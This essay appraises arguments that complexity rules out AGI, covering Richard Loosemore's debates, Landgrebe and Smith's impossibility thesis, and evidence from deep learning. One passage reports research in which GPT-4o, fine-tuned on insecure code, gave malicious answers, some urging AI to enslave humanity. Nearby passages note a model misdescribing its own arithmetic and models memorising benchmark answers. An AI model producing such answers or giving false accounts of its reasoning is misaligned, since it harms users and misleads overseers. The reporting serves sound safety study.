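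Loosemore based his objection on what researchers had seen when they connected many simple units that exchange messages and adapt. Most such systems behave chaotically, and some get stuck in one state. A few show stable large-scale patterns, but these usually look nothing like the rules of the individual units. A designer who tries to build a Bayesian reasoner from parts that each do a little Bayesian reasoning is assuming that the whole will resemble the parts. Loosemore expected such a machine to work for a while on knowledge its programmers had supplied, then gradually stop working as it learned for itself.

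Loosemore did not dispute that a Bayesian system with infinite computing power could handle any situation. But he argued that being able to describe a behaviour is different from knowing the mechanism that produces it. Ptolemy's followers could have described any planetary orbit by adding enough epicycles, or circles moving on circles, even though planets do not move that way.

Yudkowsky asked for one example of a technical understanding from this field that helps people make better-than-random guesses about specific observable outcomes. He said he was quite open to finding that he needed complexity theory, but he had limited time for study and needed a reason to spend it there. When Loosemore did not supply an example, Yudkowsky asked again. Loosemore refused on principle, saying his criticism was "at the paradigm level". He compared himself to Copernicus, whose system at first explained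 no observation that Ptolemy's could not, so its only advantage was simplicity.

The request for a prediction was reasonable. Loosemore was asking people to abandon their designs because other adaptive systems had behaved surprisingly, and without a prediction they could not tell which designs would fail, or how soon. Yudkowsky's answer about the planets is less convincing. He said that if orbits really were ellipses but ellipses took too much computation, an astronomer using epicycles as an approximation would still need to know about the ellipses. That is a good reason to study the ideal theory, but it does not show that a machine based on the theory would work with a practical amount of computation, which was what Loosemore doubted.

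Michael Wilson, who was working on the same problem as Yudkowsky, wrote later that month that they needed far less predictability than Loosemore supposed. They had to keep an AI's goals within certain bounds, but did not have to foresee what it would think or do. Wilson accepted that people could probably build an AGI by "emergence", given enough "brute force, neuroscience and/or luck", but he thought this a very bad idea because the result would probably be hostile to human aims. He also noted that nobody had yet met Yudkowsky's challenge to give a real example of complexity theory doing something useful.

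That complaint reappears in *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a much later forum post that calls this kind of thinking "usually a trap". Its author had spent a lot of time on papers from the field and concluded that they had no real substance.

Loosemore was more careful than his tone sometimes suggested. In a postscript in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), he wrote that there were "overwhelming indications" that a full Bayesian AGI would be complex, but that he was not claiming it must be. He admitted that it might not be, and said that would be extraordinarily interesting.

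### A hundred designs a week

Loosemore formally stated the argument in *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, a paper for a 2006 AGI workshop, published in 2007. The paper is milder than the emails. In it, he wrote that deriving the global behaviour of a complex system from its local rules is "virtually impossible", and that intelligent systems arguably must involve some complexity. He concluded that AI researchers should become more empirical and do what he called theoretical psychology, which means systematically testing many possible local mechanisms to find out how each affects the performance of the whole system.

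He had described on SL4 the software he wanted for this. It would let someone who was not an expert programmer produce 100 different designs for a mind, give them all the same experiences, compare what happened inside them, and move on to another 100 the next week. Wilson doubted that people could invent designs that fast. He thought a hundred designs produced in a week would have to be either very simple or very similar, so the search would be either crude or extremely slow. He also said the approach was hardly new, since the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had tried hundreds of hand-written rules of thumb in his program Eurisko. In his experience, researchers fell back on trial and error when a system failed to meet expectations.

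Wilson had found the plan's practical weakness, which is that people can explore only a tiny part of what is possible if they have to write the designs.

### Concept-builders at war

By 2008 Loosemore was tired of being misunderstood, so he gave the AGI list an illustration, which he stressed was made up. He asked readers to suppose that evolution built minds out of "concept-builder" units. Each unit is always fighting the others, and most are asleep at any given moment. Occasionally one produces offspring or becomes obsessed with what a small cluster of other units is doing. Loosemore called this "organized mayhem".

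In Loosemore's story, this mind works because of the mayhem, and its intelligence drops "like a stone" if some of the mayhem is removed. But someone observing the mind by introspection would see something much tidier. Some units would seem to stand for concepts such as *chair*, *upside-down* or *desperation*, and when units had offspring, two old concepts would seem to combine into a new one. An engineer might well build a version in which every unit has an exact meaning and new concepts form in an orderly way, thinking that this only removed evolution's noise.

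Loosemore thought the disorder might be limited to 1% of the system, which would seem to serve no purpose, while the other 99% was understandable. In his view, engineers still could not build the 99% first and then work out the rest, because what the missing mechanisms look like would have no relationship to what they do for the system. The engineers could do no better than try every possible mechanism in turn. The cleaned-up design might also be one that no addition could make work.

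This leaves a designer with three choices:

1. Build the cleaned-up version and hope. If minds are like the one in the story, this never works.
2. Build the cleaned-up version and search for whatever is missing. This could conceivably work, but it might take a computer the size of a planet and as long as evolution took. Loosemore said that even a billionth of that effort would take forever. He put Goertzel in this group.
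3. Build something as close as possible to the human cognitive system, since evolution has already done the hard part, and adjust its parameters until it works.

Loosemore recommended the third. He said his argument was about risks, not certainties, and that nobody could measure the risk in advance. He thought it was high enough that researchers should assume the worst.

That last step needs more support than he gave it. A risk is a reason to change course only if the alternative is safer, and copying human cognition has the same problem. If an unknown 1% is essential but looks meaningless, psychologists are likely to leave it out of their models too. John Rose, whose question had prompted the message, made a similar point in his reply. He noted that a monkey's brain is already close to a human one and doubted that getting close would be enough. He also thought evolution might have missed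 some workable designs. Loosemore had already acknowledged that the third choice would work only "provided we can get close enough", but he could not say how close that was.

He also cited fifty years of disappointing AI research as evidence, writing that it was exactly what one would expect if he was right. But slow computers or a lack of data would have led to the same disappointment, and the record up to 2008 could not separate these explanations. He had told a blogger that March that no clear evidence would ever turn up, because researchers could always blame their difficulties on not having done enough work yet. They could explain any failure that way, but a success would still be informative.

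A commenter on the same blog made the simpler objection that programmers write software that works even though they cannot prove that large pieces of it are correct. Computer scientists have known since Turing that there is no general way to work out what a program will do from its text. Loosemore replied that he feared the effects of ordinary design decisions, not a lack of proofs. Those decisions could lead researchers into a region of the space of possible designs where no solution exists, with nothing to warn them.

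### Four features

In April 2008 Loosemore tried to say which systems he meant. He wrote on his blog that four characteristics are enough to put a system beyond understanding, if its components interact in ways that involve all of them:

- memory, so that what a component did earlier affects what it does now
- development, so that components adapt or change their character over time
- identity, so that the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, and not just on what type they are
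- nonlinearity, so that effects are not in proportion to their causes

He told readers to look for any system in physics or engineering with all four, and said they would not find one that anybody understands. He added that no engineer had ever tried to make such a system produce an overall behaviour chosen in advance.

This was much closer to what Yudkowsky had asked for, because people could look for counterexamples. Ed Porter promptly looked for some. He could not think of one immediately, but he was sure AI researchers had built many, and he asked the list for evidence on either side. He suggested three long-running research programs, Soar, LIDA and MicroPsi, which model human-like thinking and, as far as he knew, worked roughly as their designers intended. By his account, several members then wrote in with systems that had all four features and had worked for years. His own favourite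 was Google's network of data centres, which he thought had a great deal of all four.

Ordinary software that nobody finds mysterious can meet the definitions too. A spam filter remembers which messages its users rejected, adapts as they reject more, treats each sender individually and blocks a message when its score crosses a threshold. Loosemore could answer that the parts of a spam filter hardly interact, and his blog did specify interacting components. But then the amount of interaction matters as well as the four features, and he had not said how much interaction is too much.

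According to Porter, Loosemore eventually narrowed his claim to say that the four features would make it impossible to design a *powerful AGI*, though they might be harmless in lesser systems. Porter complained that Loosemore gave no standard for deciding at what scale the trouble starts. The complaint is fair, because no existing system can be a counterexample to the narrower claim when the claim covers none of them. Porter agreed that getting a largely self-organising system to behave as planned could prove a very significant problem, and he said Goertzel agreed too. They differed from Loosemore over whether careful design could control it.

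### An infinite magnet

In October 2008 Loosemore sent the list a news report about a theorem. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, had studied the Ising lattice, a standard model of a magnet. It is a grid of "spins", each 0 or 1, in which only adjacent spins affect one another. The energy of an arrangement is

H = Σ c_xy s_x s_y + Σ M_x s_x

where s_x is the state of the spin at position x, c_xy is the strength of the interaction between neighbours x and y, and M_x is an outside magnetic field acting on x. The arrangement with the lowest energy is the ground state. Gu and colleagues showed that, for some infinite lattices, no general method can get from the interactions to large-scale properties of the ground state, such as the proportion of spins that are 1. In outline:

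1. Choose the interactions in a small block of spins so that, when the block has its lowest energy, the spins along its bottom edge are a chosen logical function of the spins along its top edge.
2. Repeat such blocks across the plane so that each row of blocks computes the next step of a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life. Time in the game becomes distance down the lattice.
3. Use an outside field to fix the spins along the first edge. They now act as the input, and the ground state is a complete record of the computation that follows.
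4. Some of these games can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Questions about what they eventually do, such as whether every cell will die out, are therefore undecidable, like the halting problem.
5. Add large blocks whose spins are all 1 if a particular cell is alive and all 0 if it is dead. The overall magnetisation then depends on how many cells are alive in the long run. A method for calculating it in every case would answer the undecidable questions as well, so no such method exists.

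Loosemore was delighted, particularly by Gu's remark that some properties are "simply decoupled from the fundamental interactions". He pointed out that he did not need so strong a result, because he claimed only that emergent properties can be *practically* impossible to work with. He also noted that some neural-network researchers had proposed systems very similar to these lattices as the basis of intelligence.

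The cosmologist John Barrow called the results really interesting but said it was not clear what they meant for real, finite systems, because they concern an infinite one. Gu agreed, and said that finite systems had not been the team's goal. Gu and colleagues grant in the paper that most scientists would expect any finite system with finite energy to be computable. They defend their result by arguing that physicists need infinite idealisations to understand ordinary matter, for example when it freezes or boils. *Infinity Really is Different* (2008), a physicist's blog post about the paper, says that "more" is not enough and there has to be infinitely more. The theorem about energy gaps that Faizal and colleagues cited has the same limitation, as Nature's *Paradox at the heart of mathematics makes physics problem unanswerable* explains.

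The philosopher Paul Humphreys looked at both kinds of lattice in *More is Different…Sometimes* (2015) and concluded that the infinite results are not evidence of emergent states in real systems, though they do reveal limits in some theoretical descriptions. Older work on finite lattices would have been more useful to Loosemore, because it describes something much nearer to "practically impossible to work with". Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding the ground state of certain finite lattices is NP-hard, which in practice means that every known method becomes hopelessly slow on the worst cases as the lattice grows.

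Even so, neither theorem has much bearing on engineering. Both concern methods that must succeed for every lattice of a certain kind, while an engineer needs only one design that works. The proof by Gu and colleagues contains an example of what Loosemore said people could not do. They started with a global behaviour, the running of a chosen computation, and worked out local interactions that would produce it by arranging simple logic gates whose effects they understood, much as the builders of computers in the Game of Life had done. Loosemore could say this was the easy case, because their lattice does not learn. But it shows that people can design a system that is unpredictable in general.

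### Networks that nobody designed by hand

Since 2012 or so, most progress in AI has come from deep learning, which is a much better test of Loosemore's argument than anything available in 2008. A neural network consists of simple units. Each adds up its inputs, multiplied by adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. Engineers choose the overall layout, the training data and a measure L of how badly the network is doing, such as how poorly it predicts the next word of a text. They do not choose the weights, which start at random and change in small steps:

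w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here *w* is any one weight, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the total error rises as that weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. Engineers state the global result they want, and training finds local settings that produce it.

Nobody derives those settings by analysis, so Loosemore was right that designers would lack a formula for getting from the desired behaviour to the parts. But he wrongly assumed that without one they would have to check the possible designs one by one. Backpropagation calculates ∂L/∂w for every weight at once, using roughly as much computation as running the network two more times. Testing a billion weights by changing them one at a time would take a billion runs. The derivatives indicate which way to adjust each weight, so the search takes a large but practical amount of computing. Backpropagation also deals with Wilson's objection to 100 designs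 a week, because people no longer have to write the designs.

Large language models have all four of Loosemore's features, at least during training. Their weights hold traces of what they have learned, and the models change as training goes on. Each unit has its own weights, so it matters which units interact, and the system is deeply nonlinear. Yet companies routinely train these models towards behaviour chosen in advance, such as answering questions or writing working code. This refutes Loosemore's original April 2008 claim. It is also strong evidence against the narrower version, even if the models of 2026 fall short of AGI, because they are far more capable than anything he thought such methods could produce.

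His practical advice has not done well either. He told researchers to stay close to human cognition, but language models borrow little from it beyond a rough idea of a neuron. Loosemore did not oppose neural networks, though. In a later paper he proposed computer programs that would generate large families of models of the mind, using a generalised form of connectionism, the tradition from which deep learning grew. He and the deep-learning researchers both expected to find good mechanisms by experiment. But he wanted psychologists to guide the search, and most of that guidance turned out to be available from a measure of error and a great deal of text.

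Research on the internal workings of neural networks is harder to interpret and gives each side some support. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produces particular answers. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, internal activity representing a possible final word, such as "rabbit", appeared before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The form of this mechanism is clearly related to its function, whereas Loosemore had warned that the most important mechanisms might show no such relation.

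The same study found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit exactly. Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. Its explanation was tidy but wrong about the mechanism, much like introspection in the story of the concept-builders. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The rest may contain Loosemore's meaningless 1%, or present tools may just be unable to explain it.

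Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI came close to testing his idea of a cleaned-up mind in November 2025. They trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. The models' internal mechanisms became much easier to follow and often matched recognisable concepts. As Loosemore predicted, the models also became less capable for their size, but the loss was gradual. Larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and readability, although the researchers could not yet keep large models readable.

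Another unexpected result concerned safety. In work that first appeared in 2025 and then in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. This did not happen when the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class. A narrow change had altered the whole system in a way that nobody could have predicted from the training data. Loosemore had told SL4 that absolute guarantees of friendliness would be impossible for a complex system, and had compared asking for one to asking for proof that no tree could ever evolve a red smiley face on every leaf. As of 2026, no developer can offer such a guarantee for a large model.

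Later research was less favourable to Loosemore. Within months, researchers at OpenAI found internal activity associated with a "toxic persona" that largely controlled the effect, and showed that a few hundred harmless examples could reverse it. They had not predicted the behaviour, but once they had seen it they could find its cause and correct it. Wilson had said in 2005 that his side needed to keep an AI's goals within bounds, not predict everything else. The experiments suggest that surprising global behaviour may have a cause simple enough to find, but they do not show that anyone can reliably keep an AI's goals within bounds.

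### Sudden abilities and smooth curves

People who study language models use the word "emergent" in another sense, for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google collected many examples in 2022. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task needs ten correct symbols in a row, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability p^10. As the model gradually improves and *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, its success rate jumps from under 1% to 11% to 60%.

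This matters because a steady trend can be forecast. A language model's average error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power increase, and companies use that curve to plan very expensive training runs. Researchers found the curve by training many models and measuring them, not by deriving it from the rules of the individual units. That method is the empirical science Loosemore had recommended. The curve is also a global regularity that lets people make better-than-random guesses about specific outcomes, which is the kind of example Yudkowsky had asked for in 2005, although it came from machine learning rather than complexity theory.

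Specialists in complexity have been wary of counting language models as examples of what they study. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that a sudden improvement counts as emergence only if a simpler, higher-level description can also replace the detail underneath, as temperature and pressure replace the motions of molecules. Loosemore had emphasised what people cannot derive from the parts, whereas on their account emergence helps engineers by giving them something simpler to work with.

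Only his claim about hand-built designs remains. The systems he criticised, in which programmers specify the concepts and the rules for combining them, have not produced anything like the abilities of trained networks, and OpenCog has not led to an AGI. Loosemore predicted this and deserves some credit for it. But hand-built projects also had far less money and computing power, and perhaps nobody can write down enough knowledge by hand, whether or not intelligence has any strange ingredient. Their failure is consistent with his explanation but does not favour it over these more ordinary ones.

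This may eventually be testable. *Constructability* proposes using AI systems, with a lot of human guidance, to gradually take apart a model such as GPT-5 and rebuild its abilities as plain code that people can read. If the readable version worked as well as the original, a mind built from mechanisms people can understand would be possible, although training would have had to discover those mechanisms first. If it kept failing, and worked only when its builders put back pieces that no one understood, those pieces would be Loosemore's missing 1%.

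## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that the brain cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think complexity rules out every way of designing an AGI, whereas Loosemore thought it ruled out only the usual ones. Landgrebe founded Cognotekt, a German company whose AI systems handle insurance claims and medical bills. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo who studies how scientific databases should classify things.

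In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that AGI is impossible because human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system (the brain and central nervous system), and nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would run in a computer. They compare an AGI to a perpetual-motion machine, and they think people will never engineer even the general intelligence of a crow. In the University at Buffalo's press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the obstacles would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus, which he did not expect soon.

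*In Our Own Image* (2024) points out that the book appeared only a few months before ChatGPT. ChatGPT did not change Landgrebe and Smith's minds. They kept the core argument in the second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), which has a new chapter on the status of physics, and defended it again in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

### From complexity to impossibility

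Landgrebe and Smith define an AGI as an AI whose intelligence equals or exceeds that of humans, or one that can cope with the problems of the human world about as well as people can. Slightly simplified, their argument runs:

1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, meaning to write a program that behaves as the brain and nervous system do.
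3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They accept that brains obey the laws of physics but deny that people can use those laws to work out what a brain will do. Their argument does not rely on souls or unknown physics.

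Landgrebe and Smith say the missing models would have to be "synoptic" and "adequate". The philosopher Jonathan Simon quotes their definitions in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). A synoptic model is one that engineers can use to build a system or imitate its behaviour. A model is adequate for a set of requirements if what engineers make with it meets all of them. It can be approximate, as long as its errors do not matter for those requirements. For example, no general formula gives the paths of three or more bodies that attract one another, but NASA's approximations were good enough for its DART spacecraft to hit an asteroid 160 metres across, seven million miles away, and change its course.

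### Seven properties of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as machines, whose behaviour people can predict using physics and logic. They list seven properties of complex systems and hold that any one of them is enough to make a system complex. Human intelligence, they say, has all seven:

- **Evolutionary change.** The system gains and loses parts, and new kinds of part appear. A language picks up new words and drops old ones.
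- **Element-dependent interactions.** What happens depends on which kinds of element meet. Newton could treat every planet as a mass with a position and a velocity. In a cell, an enzyme called a kinase moves a phosphate group from the fuel molecule ATP to certain proteins and not to others.
- **Force overlay.** Several of the basic forces of physics act together. When someone stands up, gravity pulls their blood towards their feet while electrical signals make the heart pump it back.
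- **Non-ergodicity.** An average over many cases does not reveal what will happen to one case over time.
- **Drivenness.** Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down. A brain constantly burns glucose and would die without it.
- **Context-dependence.** The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps moving. A meal is part of the environment until somebody digests it.
- **Chaos.** Tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Two weather forecasts that begin with almost the same temperatures can disagree completely a month ahead.

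Landgrebe and Smith rely most on non-ergodicity. In 2026 they illustrated it with a gamble that multiplies a player's money each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average amount across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But the money of a player who wins as often as they lose shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while the average is about $13,000 because a few extremely lucky players raise it.

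The example explains non-ergodicity well, but also shows that it does not by itself prevent modelling. The change in the logarithm of a player's money has the same average, about −0.05 a round, whether one averages over players or over time. Anyone who works with logarithms can therefore predict what will happen to a typical player. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. If they are right, the difficulty of modelling those systems must come from something more than non-ergodicity.

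Chaos and drivenness do not rule out useful models either, since the weather has both and forecasts are reliable for several days. Simon grants for the sake of argument that nobody can adequately model a system with all seven properties. He notes that some mathematical questions about such systems are known to be undecidable, but adds that engineers may not need to answer them.

The link to machine learning is through the way engineers judge a trained model. They measure its average error on *n* examples:

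R = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example *i*, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference. A low R guarantees good results on later examples only if they come from the same distribution as these. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour keeps changing, so no collection of past examples can be an adequate sample of what people will do next.

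Landgrebe and Smith are right that learning from the past doesn't guarantee coping with situations that differ from it, but people have no such guarantee either. Simon points out that nobody copes with the weather by predicting it a month ahead. A traveller packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella and hopes for the best. If rough rules like that are enough for human intelligence, a machine could use them too. Landgrebe and Smith replied that the argument from coping was Simon's construction, not theirs, and agreed that it had a flaw.

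### Why they thought conversation was out of reach

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith had already applied this reasoning to conversation. They argued that an AGI must be able to converse, since even a robot that hauls rubbish has to understand a shouted warning, and they described three "insurmountable hurdles" to training a machine to do it.

One hurdle is that no known type of mathematical model fits conversation. Many standard models assume the Markov property, that the next step depends only on the present one. Conversation lacks this property, because a remark may refer to a joke from an hour earlier. Another hurdle is that conversations vary as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough examples. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith added that after very few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. The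 last hurdle is that much of what people mean is not stated in their words.

Language models have dealt with the first of these directly. A model produces each word based on all the earlier text it is given, which can now be as long as a book. The number of possible conversations matters less than it seems, because learning does not require seeing every case. Children learn to add from a few hundred sums, although there are infinitely many. Tintner's argument about the endless combinations of "cat" and "bear" failed for the same reason. The point about implicit meaning is harder to dismiss, since a model may have no information about the speaker's face, tone or past. But people leave much unsaid in one place that they say in another, and a model trained on enough text can learn it.

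In their 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that a successful machine would have to discuss an open-ended variety of topics without requiring people to make special efforts because it was a machine. They concluded that "nothing close to dialogue emulation has thus far been achieved". That was fair in 2019, when the familiar examples were Siri and Alexa. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a Turing test in which people held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time and then said which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular character. The conversations were short, and Landgrebe and Smith do not regard the Turing test as a good criterion for AGI. But ordinary use is better evidence than any test of whether machines meet the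 2019 standard, and people now routinely discuss almost any subject with chatbots at length.

In the 2024 exchange, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that chatbots can react to what users type but cannot sustain a conversation that meets anyone's psychologically demanding needs. This is a higher standard than the one they set in 2019. A trial published in 2025 provides some evidence on whether chatbots can meet it. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College gave about half of 210 adults with mental health problems access to a therapy chatbot. Symptoms among the chatbot users with depression fell by about half on average, considerably more than among people on a waiting list. But the trial compared the chatbot with no treatment, and staff monitored the conversations, so it does not show that a chatbot can replace a therapist.

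### Impossible, or beyond present mathematics?

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if present technology cannot do it, physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics, and mathematically impossible if no solution can be found "for a priori reasons of mathematics". They say AGI is impossible mainly in the mathematical sense, like a program that solves the halting problem. Their example of technical impossibility is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it uses. Less than four months after the book came out, a laboratory in California got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, although the lasers had drawn far more energy from the grid than the reaction released.

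More than eighteen authors discussed Landgrebe and Smith's book in a 2024 issue of the journal *Cosmos+Taxis* (University at Buffalo, "*Cosmos+Taxis* publishes symposium on the work of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith"). Some endorsed its argument. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, wrote the most thorough criticism.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, observes that the book contains no proof like Turing's for the halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith go through the available methods and explain why each fails. Rapaport collects passages in which they say only that complex systems do not suit any "known type" or "existing form" of mathematics. He accepts that people may not know how to model the brain, but denies that this shows nobody ever could. Landgrebe and Smith also cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as concluding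 that the necessary advance will never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and suggests that physicists before Newton might have said the same about calculus.

In their reply, Landgrebe and Smith said that the limit lies in human mathematical skills, which can describe only regularities and almost certainly have a biological basis. This weakens their position. In the book they had said that mathematical impossibility does not come from any shortcoming of human brains, but a biological limit on mathematicians is such a shortcoming. That limit would also leave open whether some other process, such as evolution or an automated search, could find what mathematicians cannot.

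Landgrebe and Smith made a larger concession in 2026, when they answered the argument that a computer could simulate a brain because physics is computable. They object that the computability of physics is a conjecture, and they are right that nobody has proved it. But they add that they do not claim a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known". They argue instead that nobody can obtain the equations for a brain or measure the starting state of its roughly 10^26 interacting particles.

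The usual argument from physics does not require anyone to measure a brain. If Landgrebe and Smith do not object to the computation itself, they are claiming only that one method of building AGI, copying the brain, is impossible in practice, not that AGI is impossible in principle.

Landgrebe and Smith also reply that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events and would not predict an open environment. However, a living person also follows a single course of events and cannot predict the environment. A simulated brain that received real sights and sounds would only need to respond to them about as well as a person does.

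Rapaport's other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect emulation when an imperfect one might do. They reply that their argument has no such premise, and that people cannot model even a foraging parrot at any level of exactness. Their definition of "adequate" allows for approximation, so Rapaport is a little unfair to them. But the definition also makes adequacy depend on what the machine is for. A model that could not predict a particular person's next thought might still be adequate for translating, planning or proving theorems.

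### From modelling to building

Even if nobody ever models the brain, AGI is impossible only if steps 2 and 3 are also true, meaning that engineers have to emulate the brain and cannot do so without a predictive model. These steps get much less attention than the brain's complexity does.

Flight is a good test of this argument because it involves turbulence, which the book describes as one of the simplest complex systems but still beyond computation. The Wright brothers had no equation that predicted turbulent air, or a model of a bird. In 1901 they tested wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and chose those that gave the most lift, and two years later they flew. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin on this: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Pilots don't need to predict each gust either, since they can correct for it when it comes.

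Landgrebe and Smith came close to accepting the point in the symposium. Two contributors, Schulz and Hastings, had taken them to mean that a machine must have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour in any situation. Landgrebe and Smith answered that engineers need some way to test a machine, but it does not have to be mathematical. As an example, they said that no mathematical model exists of how friction slows a car or aircraft tyre, yet people build tyres that work by trying out materials and measuring how quickly the tyres stop.

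A program that emulates something is itself a mathematical model of it, whereas a tyre does not have to contain a model of friction. Landgrebe and Smith could point to this difference, but it does not mean that somebody has to work the model out beforehand. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the folded shape of a protein from the order of its chemical units. Its engineers trained a neural network on the known structures of other proteins instead of deriving the shapes from the physics of folding. Landgrebe has compared this way of designing networks to alchemy, because engineers try different patterns until one succeeds. The comparison is fair, but it also means that the engineers got a useful predictor of a complex process without the kind of understanding that Landgrebe and Smith say is necessary.

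Landgrebe also notes that AlphaFold does worse on protein families with no known structure. More broadly, he thinks networks capture only regular patterns. In *Why machines do not understand*, a reply to a critic, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) wrote that a machine can at best partially emulate the mind, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. They now describe language models as partial models, useful for tasks such as producing mostly correct syntax. They argue that a partial model is not enough because intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, and even a partial disturbance of the brain, such as intoxication, impairs it. But this shows only how brains produce intelligence. Other systems might do it differently, as aircraft fly without the feathers that birds need.

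Simon rejects the comparison to weather. Nobody can predict far in advance which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a program may never predict Simon's own decisions, but an AGI does not have to copy him or anyone else. He compares this to the SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler from the 1980s that could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but that people still used to make music. The published reply to Simon does not address this argument.

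The difficulty of modelling brains is weak evidence that minds are difficult to build. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) supports Landgrebe and Smith with the example of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all their connections, but they still cannot model its behaviour. Yet programs that nobody fully understands write essays and computer code. The reviewer remarks that "we build stuff we don't understand all the time" and suggests reading the book as an argument that complexity rules out formal guarantees that an AI is safe, not the AI itself. Loosemore had made much the same point about guarantees.

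Landgrebe and Smith also discuss other routes to AGI in the book and reject them. In 2019 they had given one reason for focusing on human intelligence. Goertzel and Pennachin had defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, and Landgrebe and Smith objected that a roundworm reproducing in a compost heap would then count as intelligent. This is a decent objection to the definition, but it does not apply to a machine that could do the full range of human intellectual tasks, however that machine worked internally.

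### The quarrel over benchmarks

By 2026 the obvious reply to Landgrebe and Smith was that AI systems were doing more and more of what people do. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith respond that the tests used to show this are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix real faults in published software. The best models were scoring near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a version checked by people. In February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting those scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests the solutions had been in their training data.

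These two faults push the scores in opposite directions. Memorised answers inflate a model's score, but many of the flawed tests rejected solutions that worked, so the models were better at those problems than their scores implied. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models scored only about 23% when it appeared, though they acknowledge that its problems are longer and harder. Scores soon rose, and by December 2025 OpenAI was reporting about 56% for GPT-5.2.

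Landgrebe and Smith are right that a high score on a public test is weak evidence of general ability. But leaked answers cannot explain every AI success. An AI system found the first proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, so there was no earlier proof to leak. Landgrebe and Smith also say that AI-written code causes too many errors and outages, but they grant in a footnote that language models are very effective for programming if people carefully review the output.

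### Cars, puns and crows

Landgrebe and Smith made several more specific claims about what machines cannot do, and some of these have aged better than others.

Landgrebe and Smith wrote that people need driverless cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof would make them, and that complex systems make this impossible. No such proof exists in 2026. Rapaport asks whether anyone needs one, since human drivers have no such proof either, and suggests comparing the number of serious accidents. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. By the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That same month, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to handle such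 unusual situations badly, but this fault in a working service is not evidence that the service is impossible.

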